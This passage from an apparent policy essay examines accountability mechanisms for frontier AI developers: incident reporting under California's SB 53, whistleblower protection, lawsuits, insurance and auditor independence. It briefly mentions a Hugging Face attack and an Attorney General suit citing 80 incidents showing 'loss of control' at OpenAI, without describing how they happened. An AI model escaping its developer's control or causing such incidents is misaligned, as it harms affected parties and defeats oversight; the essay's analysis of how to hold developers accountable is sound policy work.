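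Officials receive an incident report only after a failure, so it can affect only the next release or the decision to keep a model available. California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. It also requires large developers to regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which no outsider would otherwise see.

The Hugging Face case suggests that publicising incidents works, because OpenAI's disclosure, not a state deadline, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. California's office will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but they will be anonymous and aggregated, and other developers may need the technical details to recognise the same fault in their own systems. In car regulation, which has a longer record, crash reports helped NHTSA build its case for the Autopilot recall.

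Whistleblowers can reveal what incident reports don't cover, such as a warning that managers ignored. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer in another team who discovers the same danger may have less protection. The law covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to act, but doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

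OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the firings were justified. But any employee who now talks to an embedded evaluator knows about the firings, which could make interviews less candid whatever the contracts allow.

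Internal warnings do not seem to have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months beforehand. The public read about this more than two months after the attack. Whistleblowing has worked better against rules that keep employees silent. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a condition that could cost departing employees their shares if they criticised the company, after the press reported on it. There appears to be no public case of a whistleblower stopping the release of a frontier model.

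### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to other people and can make its internal records public. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California law against unauthorised access to computer data. In November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit. He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, ITPro reports. Both cases will probably take years.

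Developers are aware of the legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings are routine, though, and do not show that the company delayed anything because of the risk.

The best evidence that liability changes an AI product comes from companion chatbots. Families sued the chatbot maker Character.AI over harm to teenagers, including a suicide. In late 2025, after a judge had let one of the cases proceed, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The families could also identify the product and produce the conversations, whereas a hospital attacked with the help of an AI model might never learn which model the criminals used.

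### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to inspect a developer. But an ordinary premium discount may be too small to affect a launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy covers the first $500 million of damage, and another month of safety work would lower the chance of a full payout from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected cost would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. If the delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales, saving $2.5 million on its premium won't persuade it to wait.

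An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would have more force if the law required developers to be insured. The United States has required this of nuclear power plants since 1957. Owners must buy private insurance and, if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's cover, share the remaining cost, which gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. In return, the law caps what they owe. Insurers would have much poorer data for a similar pool of frontier developers, because they set prices from past losses and there has been no AI catastrophe. Some insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. No insurer is publicly known to have delayed a frontier release.

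### Can a developer's auditor be independent?

An auditor under the White House accord works for a separate organisation, unlike the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. That separation should help, but the arrangement is weaker in other respects because the FAA controlled what it delegated. No official approves an AI developer's auditor or has a right to the findings, and the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

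Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* point out that accountants have the same conflict of interest. Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing in 2000. Some AI evaluators have comparable ties. Anthropic uses Accenture as an evaluator, and the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors.

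METR is in a better position because it takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic foundations and public bodies. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers have given the organization access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that annoyed every leading developer could keep its funding but have no models to evaluate. Only a legal right of access, rather than a voluntary agreement, would remove this dependence.

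*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the effect of making auditors independent of the companies they audit. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They later paid these auditors more for accuracy as well. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

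The first two changes would be fairly easy to copy. Frontier developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the auditor and set the fee in advance. Repeating the measurements is harder, because two teams can get very different results from the same AI model if one uses better software. A second team could at least check whether the first had followed its own method and reported all its results.

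Accounting rules also require rotation: in the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years so that someone new examines the books. If AI auditing organisations rotated too often, each would leave soon after learning how a developer's systems work, and few others could replace it. Keeping the organisation but changing the individual auditors every few years would lose less knowledge. A waiting period before individual auditors can take a job with the developer would also help, given how often people in this field change employers.

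Licensing lets a government exclude auditors who are incompetent or too close to their clients. The FRONTIER Act would also require licensed verifiers to warn the Commerce Department directly of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer cannot soften or delay a finding that officials receive at the same time. But direct reporting may make staff more guarded, and after the Fable 5 suspension a developer could reasonably fear how an administration would use an unfinished finding. Limiting the duty to severe dangers reduces both problems. The value of a report also depends on who receives it. A Commerce secretary with the powers in the FRONTIER Act could halt the launch, while California's Attorney General could only sue, and only if the developer had broken the law.
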